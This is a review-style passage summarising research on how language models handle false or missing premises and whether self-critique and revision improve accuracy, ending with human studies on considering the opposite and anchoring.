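Search can also make a model accept a false premise. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, gave nine models questions such as "How many eggs do tigers lay?" On average, the models declined to answer as asked 69.6% of the time without search and 60.7% with it. Search raised accuracy on similar but answerable questions from 50.8% to 65.3%. Models declined more often when the retrieved text contained evidence against an answer, but a search may not find a page stating that tigers don't lay eggs.

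### A realistic mix of questions

Many benchmarks contain far more false presuppositions than ordinary use does. Wang and colleagues therefore weight the two average scores by how often each kind of question occurs:

$$V = P_F V_F + (1 - P_F) V_T$$

$V_F$ is the average score on questions with a false presupposition, $V_T$ is the average score on sound questions, and $P_F$ is the proportion of questions with a false presupposition. The estimate of $P_F$ is 0.13, based on 100 labelled questions from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

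That estimate is rough. With only 100 questions, sampling error alone gives a 95% range of about 8% to 21%. A second annotator disagreed on 15 of the labels, more than the number of false presuppositions found. Earlier work on natural questions reported rates of 21% and 25%.

The table applies the 13% figure to Gemini's scores on Cancer-Myth without retrieval. The averages come from the published share of replies at each score.

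| Method | False presupposition | Sound question | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 2.19 | 5.00 | 4.63 |
| Prompt tuned on both kinds of question | 3.01 | 4.89 | 4.65 |
| Look for errors first, in one prompt | 3.16 | 3.90 | 3.80 |
| Extract, check, then answer | 3.30 | 3.87 | 3.80 |
| Pipeline with written feedback (PreWoMe) | 4.52 | 3.64 | 3.75 |
| Prompt tuned only on false presuppositions | 4.90 | 2.56 | 2.86 |
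| Yes/no check for false assumptions | 4.70 | 1.21 | 1.66 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that direct answering is the best method under this weighting. Sound questions make up 87% of the total, and direct answering almost never challenges them. In this table, however, it effectively ties with the prompt tuned on both kinds of question, which scores 0.02 higher. That prompt improved the score on false presuppositions while losing little on sound questions, so checking does not have to lower the score on sound questions by much.

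The fact-checking rates from Cancer-Myth are per presupposition, so they can't be applied directly to whole questions. One question can contain several presuppositions, and the extraction step may word them differently from the hand-written versions. For example, if users ask 1,000 questions and 130 contain a false presupposition, treating the rates as per-question would give 121 caught errors and 585 false alarms, but the actual counts could differ.

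The scores for whole replies are a better guide. At Gemini's Cancer-Myth rates, direct answering would earn a 5, for a full correction, on about 38 of the 130 questions with false assumptions, and would cast doubt on none of the 870 sound ones. The extract-and-check pipeline would earn a 5 on about 74, but about 278 of its replies to sound questions would reject the question or consist mostly of needless doubt. The pipeline would make between seven and eight bad challenges for every additional full correction.

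This could still be worth it in medicine, where one patient who acts on a myth may suffer more than eight patients combined who read an unnecessary objection. The weighted score counts a lost point the same in both cases. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that false presuppositions may be more common in medical questions. On these scores, the basic pipeline would beat direct answering if just over half of the questions had a false presupposition, by a break-even calculation like the one for fixes and breaks. PreWoMe would beat direct answering above about 37%.

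The scoring also makes direct answering look better than it is. On a sound question, the grader checks only whether the reply treated the question as normal, so a wrong answer can still get a 5. The weighted score therefore measures how well a method decides when to object, but not whether it answers sound questions correctly.

### When the question lacks a fact

Some questions cannot be answered because they leave something out. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines a missing-premise problem as one that had a single valid answer until someone removed a necessary premise. For example, if a problem gives the number of sprints a runner does each week but not their length, nobody can work out the weekly distance.

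They built four sets of such problems:

- 50 formulas with undefined variables, such as "What is the value of ln(a + b)?"
- 300 elementary word problems paired with the wrong question
- 582 problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, each with one number removed
- 58 harder competition problems, each with one premise removed by hand

A model passed if it noticed that information was missing and either declined to answer or asked for it. On the incomplete GSM8K problems, the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 passed only 16.5% of the time, compared with 46.9% for GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model. R1 wrote an average of 3,246 tokens on these problems and 1,226 on the complete versions, while GPT-4o wrote about 200 on both. However, OpenAI's o1, which is also a reasoning model, passed 55.7% of the time.

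R1's reasoning usually included doubts about whether the problem was solvable. Fan and colleagues split its chains of thought into steps and had GPT-4o mark any step that expressed such a doubt. At least one appeared in 95.5% of R1's responses, and the first came around step 2 on average. This test is generous, because a single passing doubt in a long response counts, but that doesn't fully explain the gap between 95.5% and 16.5%.

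Newer models still have this gap. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, used a stricter measure, checking whether the reasoning explicitly recognised the missing information. They tested two open-weight reasoning models on Fan and colleagues' problems and on parts of *AbstentionBench* (2025), a benchmark of questions that models should decline to answer directly. These are the results for Qwen3-30B-Thinking.

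| Method | Recognises the gap | Abstains | Correct on complete questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 52.9% | 21.1% | 97.5% |
| Prompt to check for missing information first | 72.8% | 65.8% | 94.0% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning on such questions | 69.4% | 63.6% | 96.1% |
| Judge-Then-Solve training | 72.9% | 72.4% | 93.4% |

The prompt alone tripled the abstention rate and lowered accuracy on complete questions by 3.5 points. Some of that loss may come from the prompt's instruction to answer in as few tokens as possible, rather than from checking. If a correct abstention is worth as much as a correct answer, the prompt improves the overall score when more than about 7% of questions lack a necessary fact. That is a much better tradeoff than any version of the presupposition pipeline achieved on Cancer-Myth.

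Judge-Then-Solve trains the model to write a verdict on whether the question is answerable, and to stop if it isn't. Qwen then abstained in 99.3% of the cases where it recognised a gap, up from 40%. It recognised almost the same share of gaps as with the prompt, so the extra benefit over prompting came from abstaining more often once it had recognised a gap.

### Finding, judging and acting

A missing fact is probably easier to handle than a false premise because the model can notice the gap just by reading the question. To reject a cancer myth, it has to know something about cancer. A missing fact also interrupts the calculation, whereas the model can keep reasoning from a false premise.

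Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, added an unsupported premise to maths problems that lacked information needed to solve them. When the premise was useless ("Given that Jones was born in Ohio"), a model replied that the problem contained no financial information. When it was usable ("Given that Jones sells each of them for $3"), the model multiplied 14 by 3 and answered $42, without commenting on where the price came from. Across four models, usable premises lowered the rate at which models flagged a problem by 8 to 30 points.

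Madiraju notes that a user is entitled to say "suppose the price is $3", so accepting that figure isn't necessarily a mistake. It is a mistake when the figure comes from a faulty search result or another program. Still, the result suggests that models often notice an assumption only when they lack a value to calculate with, and a false presupposition rarely leaves them without one.

Making a model classify the question first doesn't reliably fix this. When Madiraju had a small Gemma model label each question as one to answer, ask about or reject, its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 60.8% to 39.2%. It also correctly rejected fewer contradictory questions, 5% instead of 30%. This result comes from one prompt on one small model, so Gu and colleagues' better result with a larger model is more relevant to current systems.

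Detecting a gap in a question and acting on it seem to be partly separate in language models. Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, trained one probe to predict from a model's activations whether a maths problem was solvable, and another to predict whether the model would call it solvable. Prompts hinting that a problem might be unsolvable made seven models abstain more on unsolvable problems, with few false alarms on solvable ones. The hints changed only the second probe's prediction in 19% to 55% of cases, and only the first's in 7% to 18%. They apparently affected what the models said about solvability more than what their activations encoded about it. The first probe was less accurate than the second, so this evidence is only suggestive.

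Training affects how models respond to a missing premise. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scored models on how they handled 274 problems with a missing premise. Asking for the missing fact earned the most points, followed by giving a formula with the unknown left in it, and then by declining to answer. Stating an assumption and answering anyway lost points, though fewer than silently inventing a value. Reinforcement learning on only answerable problems raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K from 83.7% to 93.9%, but cut its missing-premise score from 22.8 to 8.7. When about 30% of the training problems had a missing premise and the reward followed the same ranking, the missing-premise score rose to 51.7 and GSM8K accuracy was 91.5%.

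Tong and colleagues chose to penalize stated assumptions, and some users would disagree with that choice. Someone who wants a rough figure may prefer "about 900 metres, if each sprint is 100 metres" to being asked a question.

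## Does asking a model to criticise and revise its answer make it more accurate?

Revision can make answers more accurate, mainly on tasks where checking an answer is much easier than finding one. On other questions, a model may introduce about as many errors as it corrects, and asking the question afresh several times and taking the most common answer can work better. Early studies reported large gains from revision, but critics traced some of them to help that a real user couldn't give.

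### Large gains on writing, almost none on maths

In 2023, Madaan and colleagues had three OpenAI models criticise and rewrite their own answers on seven tasks, for up to four rounds. The prompts included worked examples of specific, actionable feedback. Scores rose by about 20 points on average.

| Task | First draft | After self-refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Reversing the sentiment of a text | 3.8 | 36.2 |
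| Replying in a dialogue | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Making code faster | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| Making code readable | 27.4 | 56.2 |
| Inventing acronyms | 30.4 | 56.0 |
| Writing with 20–30 required concepts | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| School maths problems | 92.9 | 93.1 |

Not all of these scores measure accuracy. The two dialogue figures show how often judges preferred each version in a head-to-head comparison, and they chose the refined reply about three times in four. In maths, the task with a single right answer to each question, scores barely changed. GPT-3.5's score stayed the same, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 each gained 0.2 points.

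Madaan and colleagues blame the feedback. ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the maths problems was that everything looked good. Its first answers were wrong about a quarter of the time, so even if every answer it criticised was wrong, it detected fewer than one in four of its errors.

The feedback was more useful for code. ChatGPT's first drafts successfully optimised 23.9% of programs. Rewriting them without written feedback raised this to 24.8%, rewriting with generic feedback ("Improve the efficiency of the code") raised it to 26.0%, and rewriting with specific feedback raised it to 27.5%. Most of this small gain therefore depended on feedback, although the experiment did not test placebo text of similar length.

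### What happens without an answer key

Huang and colleagues challenged the idea that models can correct their own reasoning. Some earlier experiments had stopped revising an answer as soon as it matched the correct one, so revision could fix wrong answers but could not make a right answer wrong. Huang and colleagues ran the procedure with and without using the correct answers to decide when to stop.

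| Model and test | First answer | Revised, with answer key | Revised once, no key | Revised twice, no key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |

The answer key alone could explain most of the gain on CommonSenseQA, where each question has five options. Someone who guesses again after each wrong answer, without repeating one, has a 1/4 chance of being right on the first retry and a 1/3 chance on the second. Two retries would fix half of the missed questions:

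$$\frac{1}{4} + \frac{3}{4} \times \frac{1}{3} = \frac{1}{2}$$

This would raise GPT-3.5's score from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to its actual score of 89.7%. It would raise GPT-4's score to 91.0%, which is higher than its actual score.

The instruction to "find problems with your answer" probably contributed to GPT-3.5's sharp drop in accuracy on CommonSenseQA, since it assumes that there are problems. In one example, the model correctly calculated that a man who eats two yogurts a day, at four for $5, spends $75 in 30 days. When prompted to find problems, it wrongly identified a mistake in the calculation and changed its answer to an incorrect one.

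More neutral prompts did less harm to a stronger model. When told to "Verify whether your answer is correct, and provide an explanation", GPT-4 Turbo got one fewer answer right out of 200 on each test after two rounds, which shows no benefit but isn't evidence of harm. Llama 2 lost about 20 points on both tests with the same prompt.

Huang and colleagues limit their conclusion to reasoning. They accept that revision may help with style or safety, where models can judge their responses more accurately. Their conclusion is therefore compatible with many of the gains that Madaan and colleagues reported.

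### Better first prompts

Huang and colleagues also argued that an unclear prompt made some of the first drafts in the self-refinement study worse than they needed to be. In the task with 20 to 30 required concepts, the first prompt didn't clearly state that the text had to include all of them, but the feedback prompt asked the model to identify the missing ones. When Huang and colleagues clearly stated this requirement in the first prompt, GPT-3.5's first drafts covered 81.8% of the concepts, more than the 67.0% that Madaan and colleagues reported after refinement. Applying the original feedback procedure to these drafts lowered coverage to 75.1%.

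This explanation is convincing for that task but less so for the code results, where specific feedback did slightly better even though the generic feedback also restated the goal.

Kamoi and colleagues argue that much of the dispute arose because researchers were testing different claims without separating them. In their 2024 survey, they found no reliable evidence that prompting alone lets models improve their best answers, except on tasks that are unusually easy to check, such as those whose answers split into separate parts. Reliable outside feedback did help. Too few studies had used strong baselines to show whether self-correction beats other methods.

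### Finding an error and fixing it

Self-correction is based on the hope that models can recognise errors more easily than they can avoid them. Kamoi and colleagues conclude that generating the feedback is the bottleneck. As with revision triggered by low confidence, the effect on accuracy depends on which answers the critique flags. Checking against an answer key flags every wrong answer and no right ones. A poor critic can miss most wrong answers, as ChatGPT does on maths, or flag many right ones because it always finds a problem when told to look for one.

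When Huang and colleagues used the answer key to identify GPT-3.5's wrong GSM8K answers, the model corrected about 35% of them within two rounds. Some of these corrections may have been lucky second tries, since they left the model's randomness on. Still, GPT-3.5 could often correct an answer once it knew the answer was wrong. Its accuracy fell slightly when it had to revise without the key. Zhang cites a 2024 study in which Tyen and colleagues similarly found that models struggled to find reasoning errors but could correct them when told where they were.

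Models can have trouble choosing a fix as well as finding the error. Madaan and colleagues examined 35 cases in which self-refinement failed on code or maths. The feedback put the error in the wrong place in 33% of them and suggested an inappropriate fix in 61%. In the other 6%, the feedback was good but the model carried it out badly.

The feedback was partly incorrect in 33% of the 35 successes examined. A model can therefore improve its answer after a flawed critique, so an improvement doesn't show that the whole critique was right or that the model used all of it.

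### Puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to check

More recent evidence supports the idea that the effect of self-correction depends on the task. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested intrinsic self-correction on three kinds of benchmark. They set the temperature to 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's choice of tokens.

They used two procedures. For logic puzzles and word games, a model answered, then received the question and its own answer with an instruction to check the answer and keep or change it. The other procedure added a separate written critique before the revision, and was used for BBEH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, and for multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which covers expert-level academic subjects.

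The logic puzzles are Boolean satisfiability (SAT) problems. The model has to set each variable to true or false so that every clause in a list holds. A clause might require that x14 or x19 be true. One puzzle has 19 variables, which gives 524,288 assignments, but checking any one of them against the puzzle's 40 clauses takes only 40 short steps.

This table shows scores before and after revision. Scores in the four SAT, BBEH and HLE columns and the Hangman column are percentages, while Wordle and Codenames have their own scales.

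| Model | SAT | BBEH, short answer | BBEH, multiple choice | HLE, multiple choice | Wordle | Hangman | Codenames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.62 → 64.96 | 17.04 → 25.67 | 27.75 → 26.50 | 9.50 → 12.50 | 0.018 → 0.003 | 34.17 → 35.83 | 1.178 → 1.215 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.64 → 93.59 | 28.75 → 31.92 | 35.00 → 34.50 | 11.00 → 13.50 | 0.307 → 0.365 | 42.92 → 43.75 | 0.990 → 0.889 |
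| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.63 → 92.74 | 35.34 → 46.99 | 39.00 → 42.75 | 13.50 → 20.00 | 0.039 → 0.060 | 42.50 → 51.67 | 0.950 → 1.030 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.68 → 82.91 | 38.20 → 43.40 | 42.00 → 47.75 | 16.50 → 23.50 | 0.088 → 0.275 | 46.67 → 48.75 | 1.198 → 1.289 |
| Gemini Pro | 97.00 → 100 | 80.88 → 82.30 | 84.00 → 85.07 | 34.16 → 35.40 | 0.423 → 0.437 | 55.83 → 58.33 | 1.890 → 2.068 |

The last row shows results for Gemini 3 Pro Preview on SAT, BBEH and Codenames, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the rest, because Google withdrew one of the two models during the study.

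The next table gives the wrong-to-right share followed by the right-to-wrong share, both as percentages of all questions.

| Model | SAT | BBEH, short answer | BBEH, multiple choice | HLE, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 32.5 / 2.1 | 12.7 / 4.1 | 8.5 / 9.75 | 9.0 / 6.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9 / 0.0 | 9.9 / 6.8 | 12.75 / 13.25 | 11.0 / 8.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.5 / 0.4 | 14.1 / 2.4 | 7.0 / 3.25 | 15.0 / 8.5 |
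| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 22.6 / 0.4 | 14.8 / 9.6 | 15.5 / 9.75 | 15.5 / 8.5 |
| Gemini Pro | 3.0 / 0.0 | 1.8 / 0.4 | 4.0 / 2.93 | 10.56 / 9.32 |

How often revision makes right answers wrong can vary widely between tasks, even for the same model. On SAT, Mistral Large nearly doubled its accuracy while changing only 2.1% of all answers from right to wrong, and Claude Haiku 4.5 changed none. On multiple-choice BBEH, however, Haiku corrected 51 answers and spoiled 53, or 38% of those it had initially got right.

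The HLE gains look more like the result of Haiku largely replacing one set of guesses with another. It got 22 of the 200 questions right at first and 27 after revision, but only five were right both times. About three would have been right both times if the two sets of answers were unrelated.

### What the SAT result can and can't establish

Stav and colleagues did not run a second-sample control. Luck alone can't explain the SAT result, because Mistral Large should average about 35% on a fresh attempt with the original prompt. But the revision prompt told the model to check the clauses one by one, which the original prompt didn't. A fresh attempt with that advice, but no earlier answer to criticise, might also have scored well above 35%.

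The problem is worse for BBEH. The first prompt called the model a "precise short-answer engine" or a multiple-choice equivalent and asked for an answer in a fixed format, while the revision prompt allowed step-by-step reasoning. Stav and colleagues checked that the revision prompts added no hidden labels or new facts about the task, which answers part of the criticism about weak first prompts. But some of the gain may still come from reasoning rather than criticism. HLE avoids this problem because both prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning.

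The same difference complicates their analysis of which tasks benefit. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rated how easy the answers to 23 BBEH subtasks are to verify and how much reasoning each subtask requires. Across subtasks, the average gain had a rank correlation of 0.65 with verifiability and 0.54 with the reasoning required (1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly). The correlation with verifiability ranged from 0.13 for Gemini 3 Pro to 0.68 for Haiku.

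Movie recommendation, which scored low on both measures, lost 4.3 points after revision, while word sorting, which is fairly easy to verify, gained 7.9. The largest gain, 16.2 points, was on zebra puzzles, which involve combining clues to work out who has what. The raters gave these puzzles a verifiability score of only 36 out of 100 but a reasoning score of 97. Having room to reason may explain that gain, though checking the clues could also have helped.

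Revision in the word games was less consistent. In Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue that should lead a teammate to certain words and away from others. Haiku changed its clue in 98.7% of cases, and its score fell. Mistral Large changed 0.0% (rounded) of its Wordle guesses, yet its score dropped from 0.018 to 0.003. That drop probably reflects variation between runs, so differences of this size in the other Wordle scores are weak evidence that revision had an effect.

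The prompts in these experiments presented the first answer as a "proposed solution" or, in Wordle and Hangman, as another player's suggestion. In an ordinary chat, a user who asks a chatbot to check what it just wrote makes it clear that the answer is the chatbot's own, and the model may react differently.

### Gains and losses across more methods

Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared a wider range of methods in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, using a benchmark called CorrectBench. They averaged results over several models, with about 100 questions per dataset. Each figure below is a change in percentage points from a plain prompt.

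| Method | HotpotQA | GPQA | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, no revision | +2.53 | −2.04 | +5.50 | −2.53 |
| Criticise and improve (RCI) | −1.09 | +1.42 | +0.54 | −0.20 |
| Ask and answer checking questions (CoVe) | +2.28 | +18.85 | +5.77 | +4.18 |
| Self-refinement | +4.73 | +22.13 | +5.28 | +6.65 |
| Written reflections, no tools (Reflexion) | −11.24 | +0.69 | −18.82 | −10.11 |
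| Written reflections, with tools (Reflexion) | +7.22 | +8.29 | +3.41 | +6.24 |

Tie and colleagues conclude that self-correction improves accuracy, especially on complex tasks. The MATH results give this some support, since self-refinement raised accuracy there and chain of thought did not. But on GSM8K, a single pass with chain of thought did as well as self-refinement. RCI, one of the methods Huang and colleagues had criticised, barely changed accuracy on any of these four datasets.

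The large GPQA gains are suspicious. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing should score about 25%, but the plain prompt scored only 18.56%. Some of the first answers may have been in a format that the scoring couldn't parse. The results also show other signs of instability. In a separate analysis of 150 MATH problems, Reflexion without tools scored 4.3 points higher than the plain prompt, rather than 10 points lower.

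Tie and colleagues also measured fix and break rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on three difficult datasets. With CoVe, the model fixed 40.8% of its wrong answers and broke 7.5% of its right ones. Rearranging the earlier break-even formula shows that revision helps as long as the initial accuracy is below

$$\frac{f}{f + b} = \frac{40.8}{40.8 + 7.5} \approx 84\%$$

This is encouraging for hard questions, but the gain on easy ones is likely to be small. Claude started at about 88% on HotpotQA, and CoVe's fix and break rates for that dataset would raise that by only about 0.2 points.

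Zhang's study of 29 open-weight models is less favourable to revision. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ (a set of yes/no reading questions), 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and 9 of 26 on a test of causal inference. On BoolQ, Llama 3.1 70B corrected 122 wrong answers but changed 159 correct answers to wrong ones.

One of the largest gains in that study was on GSM8K, where Llama 3.1 8B corrected 381 wrong answers, changed 44 right answers to wrong ones, and improved its accuracy by 25.5 points. But its accuracy before revision was only 17.4%, while the same model scored about 82% on CorrectBench's GSM8K questions with a plain prompt. The difference in questions can't plausibly explain that gap. The first answers in Zhang's experiment were probably far from the model's best, and revision made up only part of the shortfall.

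### Criticism or more attempts?

Another way to use the extra tokens is self-consistency, which means having the model answer the same question several times and taking the most common answer. This works when the wrong attempts are spread across different answers, so that the correct answer comes up most often.

Huang and colleagues compared multi-agent debate, where copies of a model read and criticise one another's answers, with self-consistency, which takes the most common of several independent answers. With six responses per question on GSM8K, debate scored 83.2% and self-consistency scored 85.3%. With nine, debate scored 83.0% and self-consistency scored 88.2%. Both methods beat the 76.7% from a single answer, but self-consistency was more accurate without any criticism. The experiment tested debate between copies, so it doesn't directly settle whether one model should criticise its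 own work.

Li, Yang and Ettinger (2024), in *When Hindsight is Not 20/20*, addressed that question more directly. They had GPT-3.5 answer each question four times, write a critique of each answer, and then produce a final answer from all four answers and critiques. In a control condition, the model received only the four answers.

| Test | One answer | Four answers, no critiques | Four answers with critiques |
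|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, accuracy | 80.3% | 80.8% | 76.2% |
| TruthfulQA, similarity to reference answers (BLEURT) | 66.8 | 60.7 | 72.8 |

On 1,000 HotpotQA questions that the researchers marked by hand, critiques lowered accuracy by 4.6 points compared with the control. The control had the same number of candidate answers, so extra candidates can't explain the drop. On TruthfulQA, critiques helped. The control didn't match the total amount of text, so these differences could still reflect the extra length as well as the content of the critiques.

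On HotpotQA, critiques did the most harm when the model's first four answers were already reliable. Li and colleagues then added wrong candidate answers and found that critiques stopped helping once about 20% of the candidates were right on easy questions, 30% on medium ones and 50% on hard ones. Some of this pattern is unavoidable, because a critique can't lead the model away from a right answer if none of the candidates is right. But they also found that critiques made the model less likely to follow the majority, which lowered accuracy when the majority was right.

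They suggest generating several fresh answers and asking the model to reflect if the answers differ. If they agree, a critique is unlikely to help, although the model can still be consistently wrong. *Beyond Surface Alignment*, a dissertation (Yang, 2026), reports the same HotpotQA experiment and results, so the evidence is still limited to models from 2024 and earlier.

Madaan and colleagues addressed the objection about extra attempts by comparing ChatGPT's refined output with four of its unrefined samples. Human judges preferred the refined version to all four. This is good evidence that refinement helps on tasks that people judge by preference. It doesn't conflict with the results on reasoning, where there is a correct answer to vote on and a persuasive rewrite doesn't improve the score.

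Neither Stav and colleagues nor Tie and colleagues compared revision with voting among several answers to the plain prompt. On the 150 MATH problems, CoVe raised accuracy from 68.5% to 75.0% but used about two and a half times as many tokens as the plain prompt. Voting among a few plain answers might have raised accuracy as much.

### Pressure to change an answer

People often ask "Are you sure?" when they suspect a mistake, so a model may treat the question as a hint that its answer is wrong, even though the question provides no evidence of an error. Li and colleagues avoided repeated rounds of revision for this reason.

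Zhang tested how much the wording of a request affects how models revise their answers. Eleven models revised the same first answers to BoolQ questions under five instructions. One neutral instruction asked the model to check its answer and change it only if the passage clearly contradicted it. Two others encouraged the model to keep its answer, and two encouraged it to switch if it saw any plausible weakness in its reasoning.

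All five instructions lowered average accuracy, the neutral one least. Stronger encouragement to switch increased the number of correct answers changed to wrong ones more than the number of wrong answers corrected. The passage and the first answer were the same each time, so the differences came from the instructions. The instructions contained more than a bare "Are you sure?" and were tested only on short yes/no answers, but the results show that pressure to reconsider can change a model's answers without making it better at judging them.

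A prompt can also make revision look safer than it is. On GSM8K, the instructions told OLMo 3 7B to keep its previous answer unless it found a concrete contradiction. The model answered the same 533 questions correctly before and after revision, so revision didn't correct any of its mistakes.

A more promising approach is to choose which answers to revise. Zhang trained simple classifiers to predict when revision would help, using features of the first response such as the model's confidence. On BoolQ, Qwen2.5 7B scored 80.8% at first, 72.3% when it revised every answer, and 86.0% when a classifier chose which answers to revise. On the causal inference test, however, revising every answer raised Qwen3 Coder's score from 56.1% to 83.7%, and using the classifier eliminated that gain. Zhang couldn't confirm that all the classifiers were tested on questions they hadn't been trained on, so the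 successes may be overstated.

### Tests, tools and training

Outside feedback can catch errors that a model repeats when it reviews its own answer. In the flight example, a model that wrongly treats Madrid and London as being in the same time zone may do so again during its review, and find nothing wrong. Checking the answer against an airline timetable can reveal the error, because the timetable doesn't depend on the model's assumptions.

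Software tests work in a similar way. The computer runs the model's code and shows whether the output is what was intended, often with a message that helps locate the problem. Huang and colleagues call this a perfect verifier when the tests fully specify what the program should do. Real tests often cover only some cases, so code can pass them and still be wrong. SAT puzzles are an intermediate case because the model does the checking itself, but the puzzle contains everything it needs and each step is simple.

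The two versions of Reflexion in CorrectBench fit this explanation. The version with tools gained 3.41 points on GSM8K, while the one without them lost 18.82. Tie and colleagues note that Reflexion was designed to use tools, so removing them may exaggerate the difference. CRITIC, another method that uses tools, lost 9 points on GSM8K, so outside help doesn't always improve accuracy.

Developers can also use outside feedback during training, so that the model doesn't need it later. Kamoi and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on large amounts of data can enable self-correction, but that researchers had not explored fine-tuning on smaller datasets. Zhang describes two newer methods that use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. SCoRe trains a model to correct itself over several turns, and S²R trains it to verify and correct its work, using feedback on the process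 as well as the outcome.

CorrectBench doesn't show how much correction training helps, because it compares all its trained models with the same baseline. The trained models include older Llama 2 models and a newer Qwen model that specialises in maths. The Qwen model, trained with a method called SuperCorrect, beats the baseline by 27.55 points on GSM8K. Much of that lead could come from its existing skill at maths, since the baseline isn't its own score before the correction training.

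## Does considering the opposite or surfacing assumptions change people's judgments?

People who write down reasons against a specific judgment usually become less overconfident and less swayed by irrelevant numbers. Writing down reasons in favour of the judgment often has no effect, and asking for too many contrary reasons can backfire. Most of the experiments measure a bias rather than accuracy, so they are better evidence that judgments change than that judgments improve. Researchers have tested listing contrary reasons much more thoroughly than listing assumptions.

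### Reasons against an answer

Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, studied overconfidence, where people give their answers a higher chance of being right than the share they get right. Volunteers answered two-choice questions, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome, and gave the probability that each answer was correct. In the first experiment, they answered ten questions directly. Before answering ten more, they wrote down every reason they could find for and against both answers and rated each one's strength.

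In the second experiment, 200 people chose an answer, wrote reasons, and then gave a probability. Some wrote the best reason for their choice, some the best reason against it, and some one of each. The table compares each group's direct answers with its answers when writing reasons. The first row is from the first experiment.

| What people wrote | Answers right | Average confidence | Overconfidence, in points |
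|---|---|---|---|
| All reasons, for and against both answers | 62.9% → 66.9% | 72.0% → 69.7% | 9.1 → 2.8 |
| One reason for their choice | 62.4% → 62.2% | 72.2% → 71.6% | 9.8 → 9.4 |
| One reason against their choice | 63.8% → 65.3% | 71.3% → 70.4% | 7.4 → 5.2 |
| One reason of each kind | 64.5% → 64.6% | 71.2% → 70.3% | 6.7 → 5.7 |

Listing all the reasons reduced overconfidence by more than two-thirds. Most of that reduction came from an increase in right answers rather than lower confidence, but the increase was not statistically significant. There is therefore stronger evidence that people judged their answers more realistically than that they chose better answers.

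Writing a single contrary reason had a smaller effect. It significantly improved calibration (how closely stated probabilities matched actual accuracy at each level of confidence), but it did not significantly reduce average overconfidence. Writing a supporting reason made almost no difference, which suggests that people already think of supporting reasons without a prompt. Effort is also unlikely to explain the effect of contrary reasons, because writing a supporting reason takes effort too.

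People found it hard to produce contrary reasons. Koriat and colleagues excluded 11 of the 66 people in that group for writing only or mostly supporting reasons, although the improvement in calibration remained significant with those people included.

Asking people for "both sides" may not improve their calibration. Koriat and colleagues expected that giving one supporting and one contrary reason would help, but they found no significant improvement. The contrary reasons in this group often only qualified the supporting ones. Another 44 people wrote a reason for each answer before choosing, and their calibration did not improve either.

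It is less clear that the content of the contrary reasons caused the effect. In the first experiment, confidence had a correlation of 0.56 with the total rated strength of the reasons for the chosen answer and 0.00 with the strength of the reasons against it. Koriat and colleagues suggest that having to give contrary reasons makes people less confident overall, but that they still rely on supporting reasons to decide which answers they are surest of.

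*Categorical Confidence* raises the simpler possibility that asking people for reasons they might be wrong just suggests to them that their probabilities are too high. The group that wrote supporting reasons controls for the effort of writing, but its instructions contained no such hint. Koriat and colleagues therefore showed that the request matters, but they did not fully separate its effect from the effect of what people wrote in response.

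### Why an instruction to be fair does less

Lord, Lepper and Preston compared telling people to consider the opposite with simply telling them to be fair. In one of their two experiments, supporters and opponents of capital punishment read about research on whether it deters murder, with some of the findings favouring each side. People in this situation tend to find flaws mainly in the research they disagree with.

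The researchers told some participants to be as objective and unbiased as possible. They told others to ask themselves, as they evaluated each study, whether they would have judged it the same way if its results had supported the other side. The second instruction reduced the bias more.

In the other experiment, participants tested an impression of someone's personality, such as whether the person was an extravert. People often do this by asking questions that an extravert would answer yes to. Here too, considering the opposite worked better than trying to be fair, whether the researchers explicitly told participants to consider it or used materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable.

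Both patterns are examples of confirmation bias, the tendency to seek or favour evidence that supports one's current belief. The comparison also helps rule out the idea that participants were just trying to please the researchers. If they were, an instruction to be unbiased should have worked at least as well, because it makes the desired behaviour more obvious.

The capital punishment instruction gave people a specific comparison to make and did not ask them to write a list. The result therefore supports considering the opposite, but it is only weak evidence on whether people need to write down their reasons.

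### Anchoring and what comes to mind

Anchoring occurs when a number people have already seen pulls their later estimate toward it. In Tversky and Kahneman (1974), people first said whether the percentage of African nations in the United Nations was above or below a number that seemed to come from a wheel of fortune. They then estimated the percentage. The average estimate was 45% among people who saw the number 65 and 25% among those who saw 10.

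Anchoring is hard to prevent. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, describe earlier experiments in which neither a prize for the best estimate nor a warning about the bias reduced it. Telling people which way the anchor would push them did not help either.

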